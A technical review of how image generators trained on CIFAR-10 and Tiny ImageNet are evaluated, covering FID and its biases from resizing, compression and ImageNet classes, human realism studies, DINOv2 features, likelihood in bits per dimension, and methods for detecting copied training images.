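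For Tiny ImageNet, the Chamfer distances are the more practical choice, although nobody has checked them against human ratings. Vashist and colleagues tested them on ImageNet, the source of Tiny ImageNet's photographs. They can also be computed for a single class, which has too few photographs for a reliable FID. The distances between 10,000 training photographs and the 10,000 validation photographs are a suitable baseline for the distances between 10,000 generated samples and the same validation photographs. If the samples have a lower Chamfer-Fidelity but a higher Chamfer-Coverage than the training photographs, the generator is probably producing typical images with less variety.

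GAN-train and GAN-test are worth adding for a class-conditional generator on either dataset, because the nearest-neighbour measures do not use class labels. A generator that swapped cats and dogs could still get excellent scores on all of them.

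## What low resolution and the feature network hide

A fault in a generated image can affect FID, KID and the nearest-neighbour measures only if it is big enough to show at 32 or 64 pixels and the feature network responds to it.

### From 32 pixels to 299

Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so a program that computes FID has to enlarge smaller images first. This stretches each CIFAR-10 pixel over about 87 input pixels and each Tiny ImageNet pixel over about 22. The network always receives 268,203 numbers, calculated from the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image or the 12,288 in a Tiny ImageNet image.

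The network reduces the enlarged image to an 8 by 8 grid, with 2,048 values at each position, then averages over the grid to get the 2,048 features. Each position corresponds to a block of 4 by 4 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, or 8 by 8 in a Tiny ImageNet image, though its values also depend on the surrounding area. Because of the averaging, the features describe what is in a picture better than where it is.

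A row of 32 pixels can show at most 16 dark stripes separated by light gaps, while a row of 299 can show about 150. Fur, feathers and fabric usually have finer patterns than that, so at 32 pixels they become patches of colour. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* that ImageNet classifiers rely mainly on texture and less on shape, so the lost patterns are probably the information Inception uses most.

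Small parts disappear too. If a horse 2.4 metres long fills 28 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, each pixel covers about 9 centimetres. The eye is smaller than a pixel and the lower legs are about one pixel wide. A viewer might still notice a fifth leg but could not see that a hoof was malformed.

Letters must be about five pixels high to be legible, which is about a sixth of the height of a CIFAR-10 image and a thirteenth of a Tiny ImageNet image. The writing on a truck or bottle in the real images is therefore usually a blur, which a generator can match without having learned anything about writing.

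Hands are a well-known weakness of image generators, but neither dataset tests them properly. CIFAR-10 has no class for people. Many Tiny ImageNet photographs include people, but if an adult is 60 pixels tall in the 64-pixel image, each pixel covers nearly 3 centimetres. A finger is narrower than that, so a hand with six fingers looks much like a hand with five.

### Different ways of enlarging an image

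Bilinear resizing fills in each new pixel with a weighted average of the nearest original pixels, so the result always lies within their range. Bicubic resizing uses more of the surrounding pixels and gives some of them negative weights, which makes edges sharper. Suppose an area with a pixel value of 50 borders one with a value of 150. A quarter of a pixel past the centre of the first bright pixel, bilinear resizing gives 150, while a common version of bicubic resizing gives 157.

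The usual TensorFlow and PyTorch programs for FID use bilinear resizing, while the clean-fid library uses bicubic resizing from Pillow, a Python image library. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021), by the library's makers, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, deals mainly with shrinking large images. A program that shrinks an image should average over all the pixels that each new pixel replaces, but the older FID programs use only a small fixed neighbourhood, which produces jagged edges and false patterns, known as aliasing.

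Parmar and colleagues measured the effect by shrinking the same real photographs of faces from 1,024 to 299 pixels with different resizing methods. The FID between the Pillow bicubic version and the versions from the older programs was about 4.3. It was 0.64 between the Pillow bicubic version and one made with Pillow's bilinear resizing, which averages properly.

Enlarging doesn't skip any pixels, so CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet avoid this problem when a program computes FID, but the choice of enlarging method still matters. *clean-fid for Evaluating Generative Models*, the library's documentation on PyPI, lists scores for two versions of StyleGAN2, based on 10,000 samples and the test set. One version trained on the photographs and their mirror images, and the other used DiffAugment, which alters images in more ways during training.

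| Dataset | Training data used | Version | Older FID | clean-fid | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | DiffAugment | 9.90 | 10.85 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | Mirror images | 11.07 | 12.96 | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | DiffAugment | 14.53 | 16.98 | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | Mirror images | 35.94 | 43.60 | 21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | DiffAugment | 15.15 | 16.80 | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | Mirror images | 16.44 | 18.44 | 12% |
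| CIFAR-100 | 10% | DiffAugment | 20.69 | 23.40 | 13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | Mirror images | 45.97 | 46.77 | 2% |

The better version stays ahead in every pair, but the size of its lead can change a lot. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, DiffAugment's lead grows from 1.2 to 2.1 points. The resizing method also affects comparisons between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With a tenth of the training data, the mirror-image version scores 10 points worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 with the older method, but only 3 points worse with clean-fid.

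For comparison, PyPI lists eight GANs trained on 256-pixel images of faces, which need little enlarging, and their scores rose by only 2 to 7 per cent. The library includes feature statistics for CIFAR-10's training and test sets, but users have to compute their own for Tiny ImageNet. It can also reproduce the older programs' scores almost exactly, which makes it easy to report both sets of scores.

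For Tiny ImageNet, aliasing could have entered earlier, when the course staff shrank the photographs to 64 pixels. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on faces shrunk from 1,024 to 256 pixels by different methods. The average FID was 4.8 with the crudest method and 6.2 with proper bicubic resizing. They suggest that well-shrunk photographs are harder to learn because they keep more detail. Someone who makes a new 64-pixel copy of Tiny ImageNet's classes could therefore get a better or worse FID by choosing another resizing method.

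### File compression

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off fine detail in each block. It also usually stores colour at half the resolution. A CIFAR-10 image has only 16 such blocks, and its colour would shrink to 16 by 16 pixels.

Parmar and colleagues saved real faces at 256 pixels as JPEGs at quality 75, Pillow's default. People could hardly tell them from the originals, but the FID between the two versions was about 21, compared with about 3 for a good face generator. The effect was smaller at 512 pixels. They didn't test anything below 256 pixels, but the trend suggests that compression would affect FID even more for CIFAR-10 samples. Saving samples as PNG files avoids the problem, because the only loss comes from rounding pixel values to whole numbers, which changed FID by less than 0.01.

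Compression can also improve a score if the reference photographs are JPEGs, as Tiny ImageNet's are. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on church photographs saved at JPEG quality 75. The generator's FID was 4.00 with uncompressed samples and 3.48 with samples compressed at quality 87. The generator had apparently learned only some of the compression artifacts. Compression might also improve scores on Tiny ImageNet, so a paper reporting an FID for this dataset should give the file format of the samples.

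### How ImageNet classes affect FID

Inception computes the score for each class directly from the features used for FID, as a weighted sum. Training has therefore shaped these features to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and they can leave out anything that doesn't help with this.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured which parts of an image influence FID most. They computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more, and calculated how sensitive FID was to each area of the added image. In images of faces, the most sensitive areas were usually outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people, so the network responded to objects such as seat belts and bow ties. In images of cats, which do have ImageNet classes, the sensitive areas were more often on the animal.

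The researchers then tried to lower the FID of StyleGAN2 without improving its images. They first selected samples so that the distribution of Inception's top predictions matched that for the real photographs. This lowered FID by 8 to 11 per cent on five datasets.

A stronger version started with 250,000 samples. A program gave each sample a weight, adjusted the weights to minimise FID, and drew 50,000 samples with these weights as probabilities. The generator itself stayed the same. The researchers also computed the distance with three other feature networks, which had played no part in choosing the samples:

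| Feature network | Training | Fall in distance, faces | Range over five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet photographs and labels | 66% | 42–72% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet photographs and labels | 37% | 17–42% |
| SwAV | ImageNet photographs without labels | 13% | 6–17% |
| CLIP | Images paired with captions | 4% | 4–11% |

The pictures did not look obviously better, even though FID fell by 66 per cent. Samples with high and low weights included similar proportions of flawed images. The small improvement in CLIP features may reflect a slight real gain, but most of the fall in FID came from matching features related to ImageNet classes. The improvement in KID was equally misleading.

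Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for spotting failed training runs and for comparing small changes to one model. They recommend more caution when comparing very different designs, because one may happen to match the ImageNet features better.

### Overlap with Inception's training data

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used images of 256 or 512 pixels in their experiments, so extending their findings to CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet involves some guesswork. Most CIFAR-10 classes have close relatives in ImageNet, which includes many dog breeds and several kinds of ship, but deer don't. Inception therefore represents deer with features it learned for other things, probably including antelopes. These features are even less reliable because CIFAR-10's photographs come from a different source and are much smaller than ImageNet's. A generator could improve its FID by matching these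 accidental features, although ordinary training doesn't directly optimize for them.

Tiny ImageNet shares its classes and most of its photographs with Inception's training data. ImageNet has only 50 validation and 100 test photographs per class, so at least 350 of the 500 training photographs in each Tiny ImageNet class must come from Inception's training set.

The classes that Tiny ImageNet shares with Inception's training data could make FID more useful on this dataset. Inception's features should distinguish a Persian cat from an Egyptian cat, which is relevant because the dataset has both. But they may also give too much weight to details that identify the class and too little to the rest of the picture.

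The shared photographs might bias FID. If Inception responds differently to photographs it trained on, new images will seem farther from the reference set than they should, raising even a perfect generator's FID. A generator that copies its training photographs would have an advantage. The effect may be small, because Inception trained on larger versions with far more detail. The resampling experiment also suggests that labels matter more than photographs. The distance measured with SwAV, which trained on ImageNet's photographs without its labels, fell much less than the distance measured with ResNet-50.

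Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did not measure how this overlap affects Tiny ImageNet scores, but a test would be fairly simple. ImageNet's validation set, which Inception wasn't trained on, has 10,000 photographs of the 200 classes. One could shrink these and 10,000 training photographs to 64 pixels in the same way, then compute the FID of each set against a third set of training photographs. If the validation photographs scored clearly worse, the overlap would be a likely cause.

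### Human judgements of realism

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) compared FID with the judgements of 1,036 paid participants. They tested 41 generators, including 13 trained on CIFAR-10, and at least 25 people judged each one. The other generators were trained on ImageNet, faces or bedrooms, all at 256 pixels. The study did not include Tiny ImageNet.

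Each participant saw images from one generator mixed with real training photographs, and classified each image as real or fake. They knew that half were real and had as much time as they wanted. After 40 practice images, they judged 100 real and 100 generated ones, and learned the correct answer after each. The measure was the error rate, so 50 per cent would mean that people were only guessing. These are the results for eight of the CIFAR-10 generators, with the Fréchet distance computed from both Inception features (FID) and DINOv2 features:

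| Generator | Type | Human error rate | FID | DINOv2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSGM-ODE | Diffusion | 43.7% | 2.12 | 148 |
| PFGM++ | Diffusion | 43.6% | 1.79 | 142 |
| iDDPM-DDIM | Diffusion | 40.0% | 3.27 | 212 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 39.9% | 1.87 | 205 |
| StyleGAN2-ada | GAN | 39.3% | 2.55 | 306 |
| BigGAN | GAN | 38.7% | 3.91 | 327 |
| NVAE | VAE | 13.1% | 32.53 | 921 |
| Residual Flow | Normalizing flow | 8.8% | 48.29 | 1,301 |

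On CIFAR-10, FID's ranking of all 13 generators has a correlation of 0.96 with the human ranking, compared with 0.97 for the DINOv2 distance. FID's correlation is high partly because the weakest generators are so much worse than the rest that any reasonable measure would rank them last.

The best generators are harder to rank. StyleGAN-XL has a lower FID than LSGM-ODE, but people mistook LSGM-ODE's images for photographs more often, and LSGM-ODE also has the lower DINOv2 distance. The difference in this error rate is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is probably real, though it is one of many possible comparisons. iDDPM-DDIM has a much higher FID than StyleGAN-XL but nearly the same error rate.

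FID was much more biased against diffusion models on the larger images. On ImageNet, StyleGAN-XL had the second-best FID of 11 generators, at 2.91, but the lowest human error rate, at 15.3 per cent. A diffusion model with strong guidance had the highest human error rate, at 33.0 per cent, and the worst FID, at 17.24. This model's reduced variety deserved some penalty, but Stein and colleagues found that a lack of variety couldn't explain the general pattern. For example, GigaGAN had less variety within classes than most of the diffusion models but a better FID than many of them.

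The study also gives an idea of how much low resolution hides. StyleGAN-XL fooled people 39.9 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, but only 15.3 per cent on ImageNet and 16.0 per cent on faces, although its FID was below 3 on all three. Resolution may not explain the whole gap, because the images also differ in subject and people are very good at spotting odd faces.

People sometimes mistake real CIFAR-10 photographs for fakes. Participants called 9 per cent of them fake when the other images came from Residual Flow, but 42 per cent when they came from PFGM++, although the photographs came from the same pool of 2,000 in both cases. At this size, people seem to recognise a photograph mostly by contrast with worse images, so an error rate near 50 per cent is little evidence of whether a generator could produce convincing larger pictures.

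### Generators that use ImageNet-trained networks

Some GANs use a network trained on ImageNet to help distinguish real images from generated ones during training. This may teach the generator to reproduce the ImageNet features that FID measures. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this on faces by comparing Projected FastGAN, which uses such a network, with StyleGAN2, which doesn't, using versions with about the same FID and similar recall. Projected FastGAN's faces were visibly more distorted, and StyleGAN2's distance from the real images in CLIP features was about 40 per cent lower.

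Generators with nearly the same FID can differ in how often people mistake their images for real ones. In Stein and colleagues' tests, two GANs trained on faces, Projected GAN and InsGen, both had an FID of 3.46, but people mistook Projected GAN's images for real ones 12 per cent of the time and InsGen's 26 per cent. On bedrooms, Projected GAN had an FID of 2.23 and a diffusion model called ADM had 2.20, but people mistook Projected GAN's images for real ones 14 per cent of the time and ADM's 39 per cent.

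StyleGAN-XL also uses ImageNet-trained networks, so its CIFAR-10 FID may overstate its quality. Its FID is 27 per cent lower than StyleGAN2-ada's, although people found the two models' images about equally realistic. But its DINOv2 distance is also a third lower, and its coverage in DINOv2 features is 0.60, compared with 0.52 for StyleGAN2-ada. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real and may come from greater variety, which participants weren't judging.

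Such generators pose an additional problem on Tiny ImageNet because the ImageNet-trained network was trained on larger versions of the same photographs, hundreds more photographs in most classes, and their labels. A generator that uses this network has much more information than one trained only on 100,000 small images, so the two should not be ranked together. Even an unconditional generator that uses the network would benefit indirectly from the class labels.

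### The case for DINOv2

Stein and colleagues compared Inception with eight other feature networks and recommended replacing it with DINOv2 ViT-L/14, which was trained on 142 million images. In their sensitivity maps, DINOv2 features usually depended on the structure of the whole picture as well as the main objects, while Inception features often depended on a single object. On ImageNet, switching to the DINOv2 distance moved StyleGAN-XL from second to eighth place out of 11, much closer to its position in the human ranking.

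DINOv2 also needs fewer samples than Inception. In a test with an ImageNet diffusion model, 20,000 samples with DINOv2 gave about the same relative error as 50,000 with Inception. One likely reason is that ViT-L/14 produces 1,024 features per image, half as many as Inception, so the covariance has about a quarter as many values to estimate. On Tiny ImageNet, a full-rank covariance requires training photographs from at least three classes with DINOv2 and five with Inception.

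On CIFAR-10, DINOv2 leaves more room than Inception to measure improvement. PFGM++ has an FID of 1.79, less than a point above what a perfect generator should score, but its DINOv2 distance is 142, compared with 31 for CIFAR-10's real test photographs. The gap suggests that images from even very good CIFAR-10 generators differ from real photographs in ways that Inception's features barely capture.

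The evidence for DINOv2 is weaker at 32 and 64 pixels than at 256. Stein and colleagues made their sensitivity maps only for the larger images, and on CIFAR-10 the overall rankings by FID and DINOv2 distance agree almost equally well with human judgments. Small images must also be enlarged for DINOv2. At its usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, each 14-by-14 patch covers only 2 by 2 pixels of the original CIFAR-10 image, or 4 by 4 of a Tiny ImageNet image. Its features can't reveal malformed fingers or illegible text any better than Inception's if the original image has too few pixels to show them.

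DINOv2 doesn't clearly solve the overlap problem for Tiny ImageNet either. It was trained without labels, but its training images include common classification datasets, very probably ImageNet among them. Using it should reduce any bias towards ImageNet's classes, but not necessarily a bias towards photographs in its training data.

The DINOv2 distance also reflects quality more than diversity, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. They measured variety within ImageNet classes with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different images in a set. With 100 images per class, real photographs scored 15.9 and the strongly guided diffusion model only 5.6, yet that model had the second-best DINOv2 distance of the 11 generators.

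### Other and newer feature networks

CLIP is the main alternative. *Rethinking FID* (2024) proposes CMMD, which combines CLIP features with a distance similar to KID's and, like KID, is unbiased. The evidence for CMMD comes from text-to-image models, which produce much larger images than CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet contains.

The version of CLIP also matters. The clean-fid library offers ViT-B/32, the small version that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used to check their results. When Stein and colleagues tested CLIP networks on ImageNet generators, distances from ViT-B/32 agreed much less with human judgements than distances from the larger ViT-L/14. ViT-B/32 is useful for checking whether an improvement in FID depends on ImageNet features, but less suitable as the main score.

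DINOv3 is newer than DINOv2 but did worse in Salvy and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests before the correction for hub points. It also produces 4,096 features per image, so a Fréchet distance based on them would need a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million separate values, four times as many as for Inception. This makes DINOv3 a poor choice for computing the distance on datasets with only 50,000 or 100,000 training photographs.

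For now, the DINOv2 distance is the best addition to FID on both datasets. Stein and colleagues report that extracting the features of 50,000 images takes about 15 minutes on one older GPU, or about 4 minutes with a smaller version of the network. They suggest the smaller network for monitoring training and the larger ViT-L/14 for the final score.

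## Held-out images: likelihood and copying

A better feature network doesn't help if a generator is repeating its training images. To find copies, researchers compare samples with the training images. Held-out photographs, which the generator has never seen, show how close a new picture normally comes to a training image. Researchers can also use these photographs to score some generators without drawing samples, by calculating the probability the model assigns to each photograph.

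### Bits per dimension

If a model gives photograph x the probability p(x), its score for that photograph is

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D,

averaged over the held-out photographs. Lower is better. D is the number of colour values in an image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 12,288 for Tiny ImageNet. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, calls it the number of pixels, but dividing by CIFAR-10's 1,024 pixels would triple the score.

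A score of 3 bits per value on CIFAR-10 means 3 × 3,072 = 9,216 bits, or 1,152 bytes, per image. An uncompressed image takes 8 bits per value, or 3,072 bytes, so a program using the model's probabilities could in principle losslessly compress the test images to three eighths of their size.

Many models use pixel values rescaled to between −1 and 1, which changes the density. The formula in *StAD* (2026) corrects for this with an offset, which is about 7 bits per dimension for that range. Omitting the offset makes the score look far too good.

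Pixel values are whole numbers, but many models spread probability over a continuous range. Such a model could get an arbitrarily good score by putting narrow spikes of probability at the whole numbers. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) describes the standard remedy, which is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every value. The score then slightly overstates the number of bits the original image needs.

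Autoregressive models and normalizing flows give exact likelihoods. VAEs and diffusion models usually give a bound or an estimate, and GANs give no likelihood at all. Estimates also depend on the method used. In *StAD*, the averages from the usual method and a faster one differed by about 0.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on ImageNet at 32×32 pixels, so smaller differences between papers' results mean little.

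The table compares Flow++, a normalizing flow from 2019, with the diffusion model of Shen and colleagues:

| Dataset | Flow++ | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.08 | 2.50 |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 3.86 | 3.01 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 3.69 | 2.91 |
| ImageNet, 128 pixels | not given | 2.59 |

The improvement on CIFAR-10 saves about 1,800 bits per image. Scores fall as resolution rises because neighbouring pixels become easier to predict from one another, so a lower score at 64 pixels than at 32 doesn't mean the model is better.

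### Good likelihood, bad samples

Likelihood and sample quality often improve together. *Conservation Laws for Diffusion Models* (2026) compared three kinds of noise for training the same network on CIFAR-10, and Gaussian noise gave both the best likelihood and the best samples. But good likelihood doesn't guarantee good samples, or the reverse, as Theis, van den Oord and Bethge argued in 2015.

A generator can score almost as well on likelihood as an excellent model even if 99 per cent of its samples are worthless. Suppose a program returns a sample from an excellent model one time in a hundred and random noise the other 99 times. It assigns any photograph at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model does, so it loses at most log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits per image. That is 0.002 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, where a score of 2.500 would become 2.502, and 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet.

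Lost variety is just as hard to detect from likelihood. If a CIFAR-10 model produced frogs a hundred times too rarely, it would lose 6.6 bits on each frog image and nothing on the other classes. Averaged over the test set, that is about 0.0002 bits per dimension. The score would become infinite only if the model gave frogs zero probability.

Conversely, a program that returns stored training photographs produces samples that look perfect, but it gives every new photograph a probability of zero. Likelihood on held-out images therefore exposes pure copying, but it is a poor measure of how good samples look. Shen and colleagues point out that likelihood depends on fine detail and exact pixel values, whereas FID reflects coarser patterns.

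Researchers who want to measure both sample quality and likelihood can follow *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (2025), which reports the FID of 50,000 samples and the bits per dimension on the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

### Two versions of ImageNet at 64 pixels

Likelihood depends on exact pixel values, so it is affected by how the photographs were shrunk. Van den Oord and colleagues' Downsampled ImageNet and Chrabaszcz and colleagues' ImageNet64x64 are separate versions of the same photographs, but papers may call either one "ImageNet 64".

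Averaging several original pixels removes some of the unpredictable variation. If averaging four pixels halves the standard deviation of random noise in an image, each value takes one bit less to describe, provided the noise is still large compared with the rounding of pixel values. This reduction is larger than the difference between 3.69 and 2.91 in the table. Real photographs contain less random noise than this example assumes, but the choice of resizing method can still easily outweigh a year or two of progress in modelling. Two scores for ImageNet at 64 pixels are comparable only if both papers used the same version of the dataset.

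Tiny ImageNet is a third case, with undocumented resizing and added JPEG compression. Its 120,000 JPEG files total about 490 megabytes, or at most 2.7 bits per colour value, which is already fewer than Shen and colleagues' model uses on ImageNet at this size. A model could therefore get a very good likelihood on Tiny ImageNet partly by learning how JPEG rounds its values. Its scores on this dataset should not be compared with those for either version of ImageNet.

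### A program that only copies

*Feature Likelihood Divergence* (Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues, 2023) describes a "copycat" that outputs its training images. Its FID is 0 against the CIFAR-10 training set, and even against the test set it has a lower FID than the best generators in the comparison.

Real generators also copy training images, though much less. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) trained 16 unconditional diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's training set, and all had an FID below 4. They drew 65,536 samples from each model, just over a million in total, and found copies of 1,280 training images, or about 2.5 per cent of the dataset. They counted each image once, even if it was copied repeatedly or had duplicates in the training set.

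*Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2025) found that different diffusion models copied mostly the same images. This suggests that something about the images themselves makes them easy to copy.

Carlini and colleagues also drew a million samples from each of several models that other researchers had already trained:

| Generator | Type | FID | Training images copied |
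|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 2.9 | 301 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 3.2 | 232 |
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 2.9 | 150 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 4.6 | 57 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 11.3 | 95 |
| NDA | GAN | 12.6 | 70 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 13.0 | 49 |

The diffusion model OpenAI-DDPM has the same FID as StyleGAN-ADA but copied twice as many training images. A few hundred copied images are not enough to explain either model's good FID, unless the model generates them very often.

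A model can also reveal that it was trained on a photograph without reproducing it. Carlini and colleagues added noise to photographs and measured how well a diffusion model removed it. From these measurements, they correctly identified 71 per cent of the training images while mistaking 1 per cent of the others for training images. The success rate rose from 7 per cent to nearly 100 per cent as training continued and FID improved.

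### When models start to copy

Marion and Wu (2026) explain in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model with the lowest possible training loss would generate near-exact copies of its training images, because its distribution would consist of small clouds of noise around them. Practical models produce new images because training stops before they reach that point.

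Diffusion models take longer to start copying when they are trained on more images. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports experiments with models of about half a billion parameters on subsets of 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. The training and test losses fell equally at first, then separated, a sign that the model had begun to memorise. The number of training steps before they separated grew roughly in proportion to the number of training images.

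Marion and Wu found the same proportionality on subsets of the same sizes, with models of 3 to 201 million parameters. Larger models began copying sooner but also produced better images before copying began. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) likewise reports that larger models can still memorise when the dataset is larger.

If the number of training steps before copying starts kept growing in proportion to the number of images, it would be about 24 times as high for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images as for 2,048 images, and 49 times as high for Tiny ImageNet's 100,000. The second figure is a rough guess, because nobody in these studies trained a model on Tiny ImageNet and its images are larger. Even when copying generally starts late, a model can copy a few images earlier, as Carlini and colleagues' results on 25,000 images show.

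*Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) explains why one model can produce both copies and new images. Suppose a small region around an image holds a share p of all the images the data source could produce. Out of P training images, about P × p will fall in this region. If that number is large, the model can blend many neighbouring images into a new one. If it is well below one, the region usually contains no training image, and the model's probability there concentrates on isolated examples.

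In experiments on CIFAR-10, models trained on very few images produced only copies, while models trained on more images produced a mixture of copies and new images. The models copied isolated training images most, and they copied more from varied classes than from uniform ones.

*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reaches a different conclusion on artificial data built from known rules, where models reproduced common examples before rare ones. Merger and Goldt's result is more relevant to CIFAR-10, but their measure may exaggerate it. They call a sample a copy if it is much closer to its nearest training image than to the second nearest. Two equally accurate copies get different scores if one original is isolated and the other has close neighbours.

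### Searching for the nearest image

Carlini and colleagues looked for copies by finding the nearest training image to every sample and flagging pairs below some distance. When they compared pixel values with a very strict threshold, nearly all the flagged pairs showed blue skies or green landscapes, because smooth pictures have pixel values close to those of many others without being copies of any. Structural similarity and distances in CLIP features didn't identify copies reliably either.

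They solved the problem by comparing each distance with its surroundings. If d₁ to d₅₀ are the distances from a sample to its 50 nearest training images, they count it as a copy when

d₁ < 0.5 × (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₅₀) / 50.

One sample with a blue sky was only 0.06 from its nearest training image, but it didn't count as a copy because many other training images of skies were about as close. Another sample did count, because it was 0.07 from its nearest training image and more than 0.2 from almost all the others.

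Comparing only the two nearest images is simpler but fails when the training set contains near-duplicates. A perfect copy of a car that appears twice in the training set is about equally close to both versions, so neither stands out. With 50 neighbours, one extra duplicate hardly changes the average. *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) uses a two-image criterion on CIFAR-10 subsets, alongside a count of matching pixel values. Copying increased by both measures as the subsets shrank, but the two-image criterion probably misses some copies of duplicated images.

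Pixel distances also miss copies that are shifted or recoloured. Many generators train on mirrored photographs, so a search for copies should include both orientations. Marion and Wu used features from SSCD, a network trained to detect copied pictures, and counted a sample as a copy if its similarity to a training image exceeded 0.6. A fixed threshold like this needs checking against held-out photographs, especially at 32 pixels.

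### The gap between training and test FID

Comparing a model's FID on training and test images is a poor way to detect copying, although the same kind of comparison reveals overfitting in supervised learning. Marion and Wu followed a model trained on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images as it went from generating new pictures to generating near-copies, and its FIDs against the training and test images stayed almost identical throughout.

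The reason is that the two reference sets are so alike. The square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality, so

|√FID(samples, training) − √FID(samples, test)| ≤ √FID(training, test).

The FIDs against training and test images can rise or fall together, but they can't differ by much. Suppose a program draws 10,000 images at random from the 50,000 training images it has stored, and these are compared with 10,000 training and 10,000 test photographs. About a fifth of the program's images will be in the training reference set. Given the real-against-real baseline of about 4.9, the two FIDs should be roughly 3.9 and 4.9, so even pure copying would produce a gap of only about one point.

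Jiralerspong and colleagues tested the FID gap by gradually replacing CIFAR-10 samples from PFGM++, a diffusion model, with copies of training photographs. They repeated this after altering both kinds of image in the same way, for example by blurring or cropping, so that quality stayed roughly constant while copying increased. The gap, computed with DINOv2 features and 10,000 images in each set, drifted in the expected direction but oscillated. It was also small compared with the difference in FID between two good GANs, which is more than 60 points.

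### Feature Likelihood Divergence

Jiralerspong and colleagues' own measure, Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD), brings likelihood back for generators that can't compute one. It treats the samples as a rough model of the generator's distribution:

1. Turn all the images into features, usually with DINOv2.
2. Put a bell curve around each of 10,000 samples, with its own width σ_j.
3. Choose the widths that give the training images the highest probability.
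4. Measure the probability that the resulting mixture gives to test images.

With d features per image, the score is

FLD = −(100/d) log p(test images) − C,

using the average log-probability per image. The constant C is set so that a perfect generator scores zero, and lower is better.

The third step penalises copying. If one bell curve accounts for a single training image at distance δ, the width that maximises the image's log-probability, −d log σ − δ²/(2σ²), is σ = δ/√d. For an exact copy, δ is zero and the curve shrinks to a spike. The spike fits the training image perfectly but gives almost no probability to any test image, so a generator that only copies gets a very bad score.

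The generalisation gap is the FLD for training images minus the FLD for test images. A negative gap means the samples fit the training images better than the test images. In the replacement experiment, the gap was the only measure that detected copying under every alteration, although the signal weakened when the alterations were large.

On real CIFAR-10 generators the gap is harder to interpret:

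| Generator | FLD, DINOv2 | Gap, DINOv2 | Gap, Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACGAN-Mod | 24.22 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| BigGAN-Deep | 9.28 | −0.05 | 0.14 |
| StyleGAN2-ada | 6.86 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| iDDPM-DDIM | 5.63 | −0.33 | −0.03 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 5.58 | −0.23 | 0.13 |
| PFGM++ | 4.58 | −0.35 | 0.06 |

With DINOv2 features, the best generators show the most overfitting, which agrees with Carlini and colleagues. Switching to Inception features changes the sign of the gap for three of the six generators. PFGM++ has the best overall FLD despite the most negative gap, because FLD responds more to quality and variety than to copying. A generator can therefore copy training images and still get a good FLD, so anyone using FLD to check for copying should also report the gap and the feature network.

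The fitted widths also help find copied training images, because sorting samples by the height of their bell curves puts likely copies first. Every CIFAR-10 generator that Jiralerspong and colleagues examined produced some. One car that appears several times in the training set was copied especially often.

### Measures that mistake other faults for copying

Two older tests are also in use. AuthPct is the percentage of samples that are farther from their nearest training image than that image is from its own nearest neighbour in the training set. The C_T score compares how far samples and test images are from the training images, and a negative value suggests copying. In Jiralerspong and colleagues' experiment, C_T detected copying only when there were many copies, and it missed the most heavily altered ones. AuthPct fell as copying increased but never low enough to signal overfitting.

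Stein and colleagues checked both against a direct search. They drew 100,000 samples from each of their 13 CIFAR-10 generators and applied Carlini and colleagues' 50-neighbour criterion. Most generators had copied some images exactly, and the stronger ones tended to copy more. They found no conclusive pixel-for-pixel copying on the 256-pixel datasets, which were ImageNet, faces and bedrooms.

The automated scores didn't match these findings well. All 13 generators had clearly positive C_T scores with DINOv2, which would suggest that none had copied anything. AuthPct was 92 per cent for PFGM++ but only 72 per cent for real test photographs, so by this measure the photographs look more like copies than the generator's samples.

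Stein and colleagues then replaced the training images with test images, which the generators could not have memorised. C_T and AuthPct stayed much the same, so they must mostly reflect something other than memorisation. In a small experiment with points on a plane, C_T was strongly negative (−16) for a model that had lost variety but copied nothing, which suggests that it responds to lost variety. Under AuthPct, most of a perfect model's points counted as copies.

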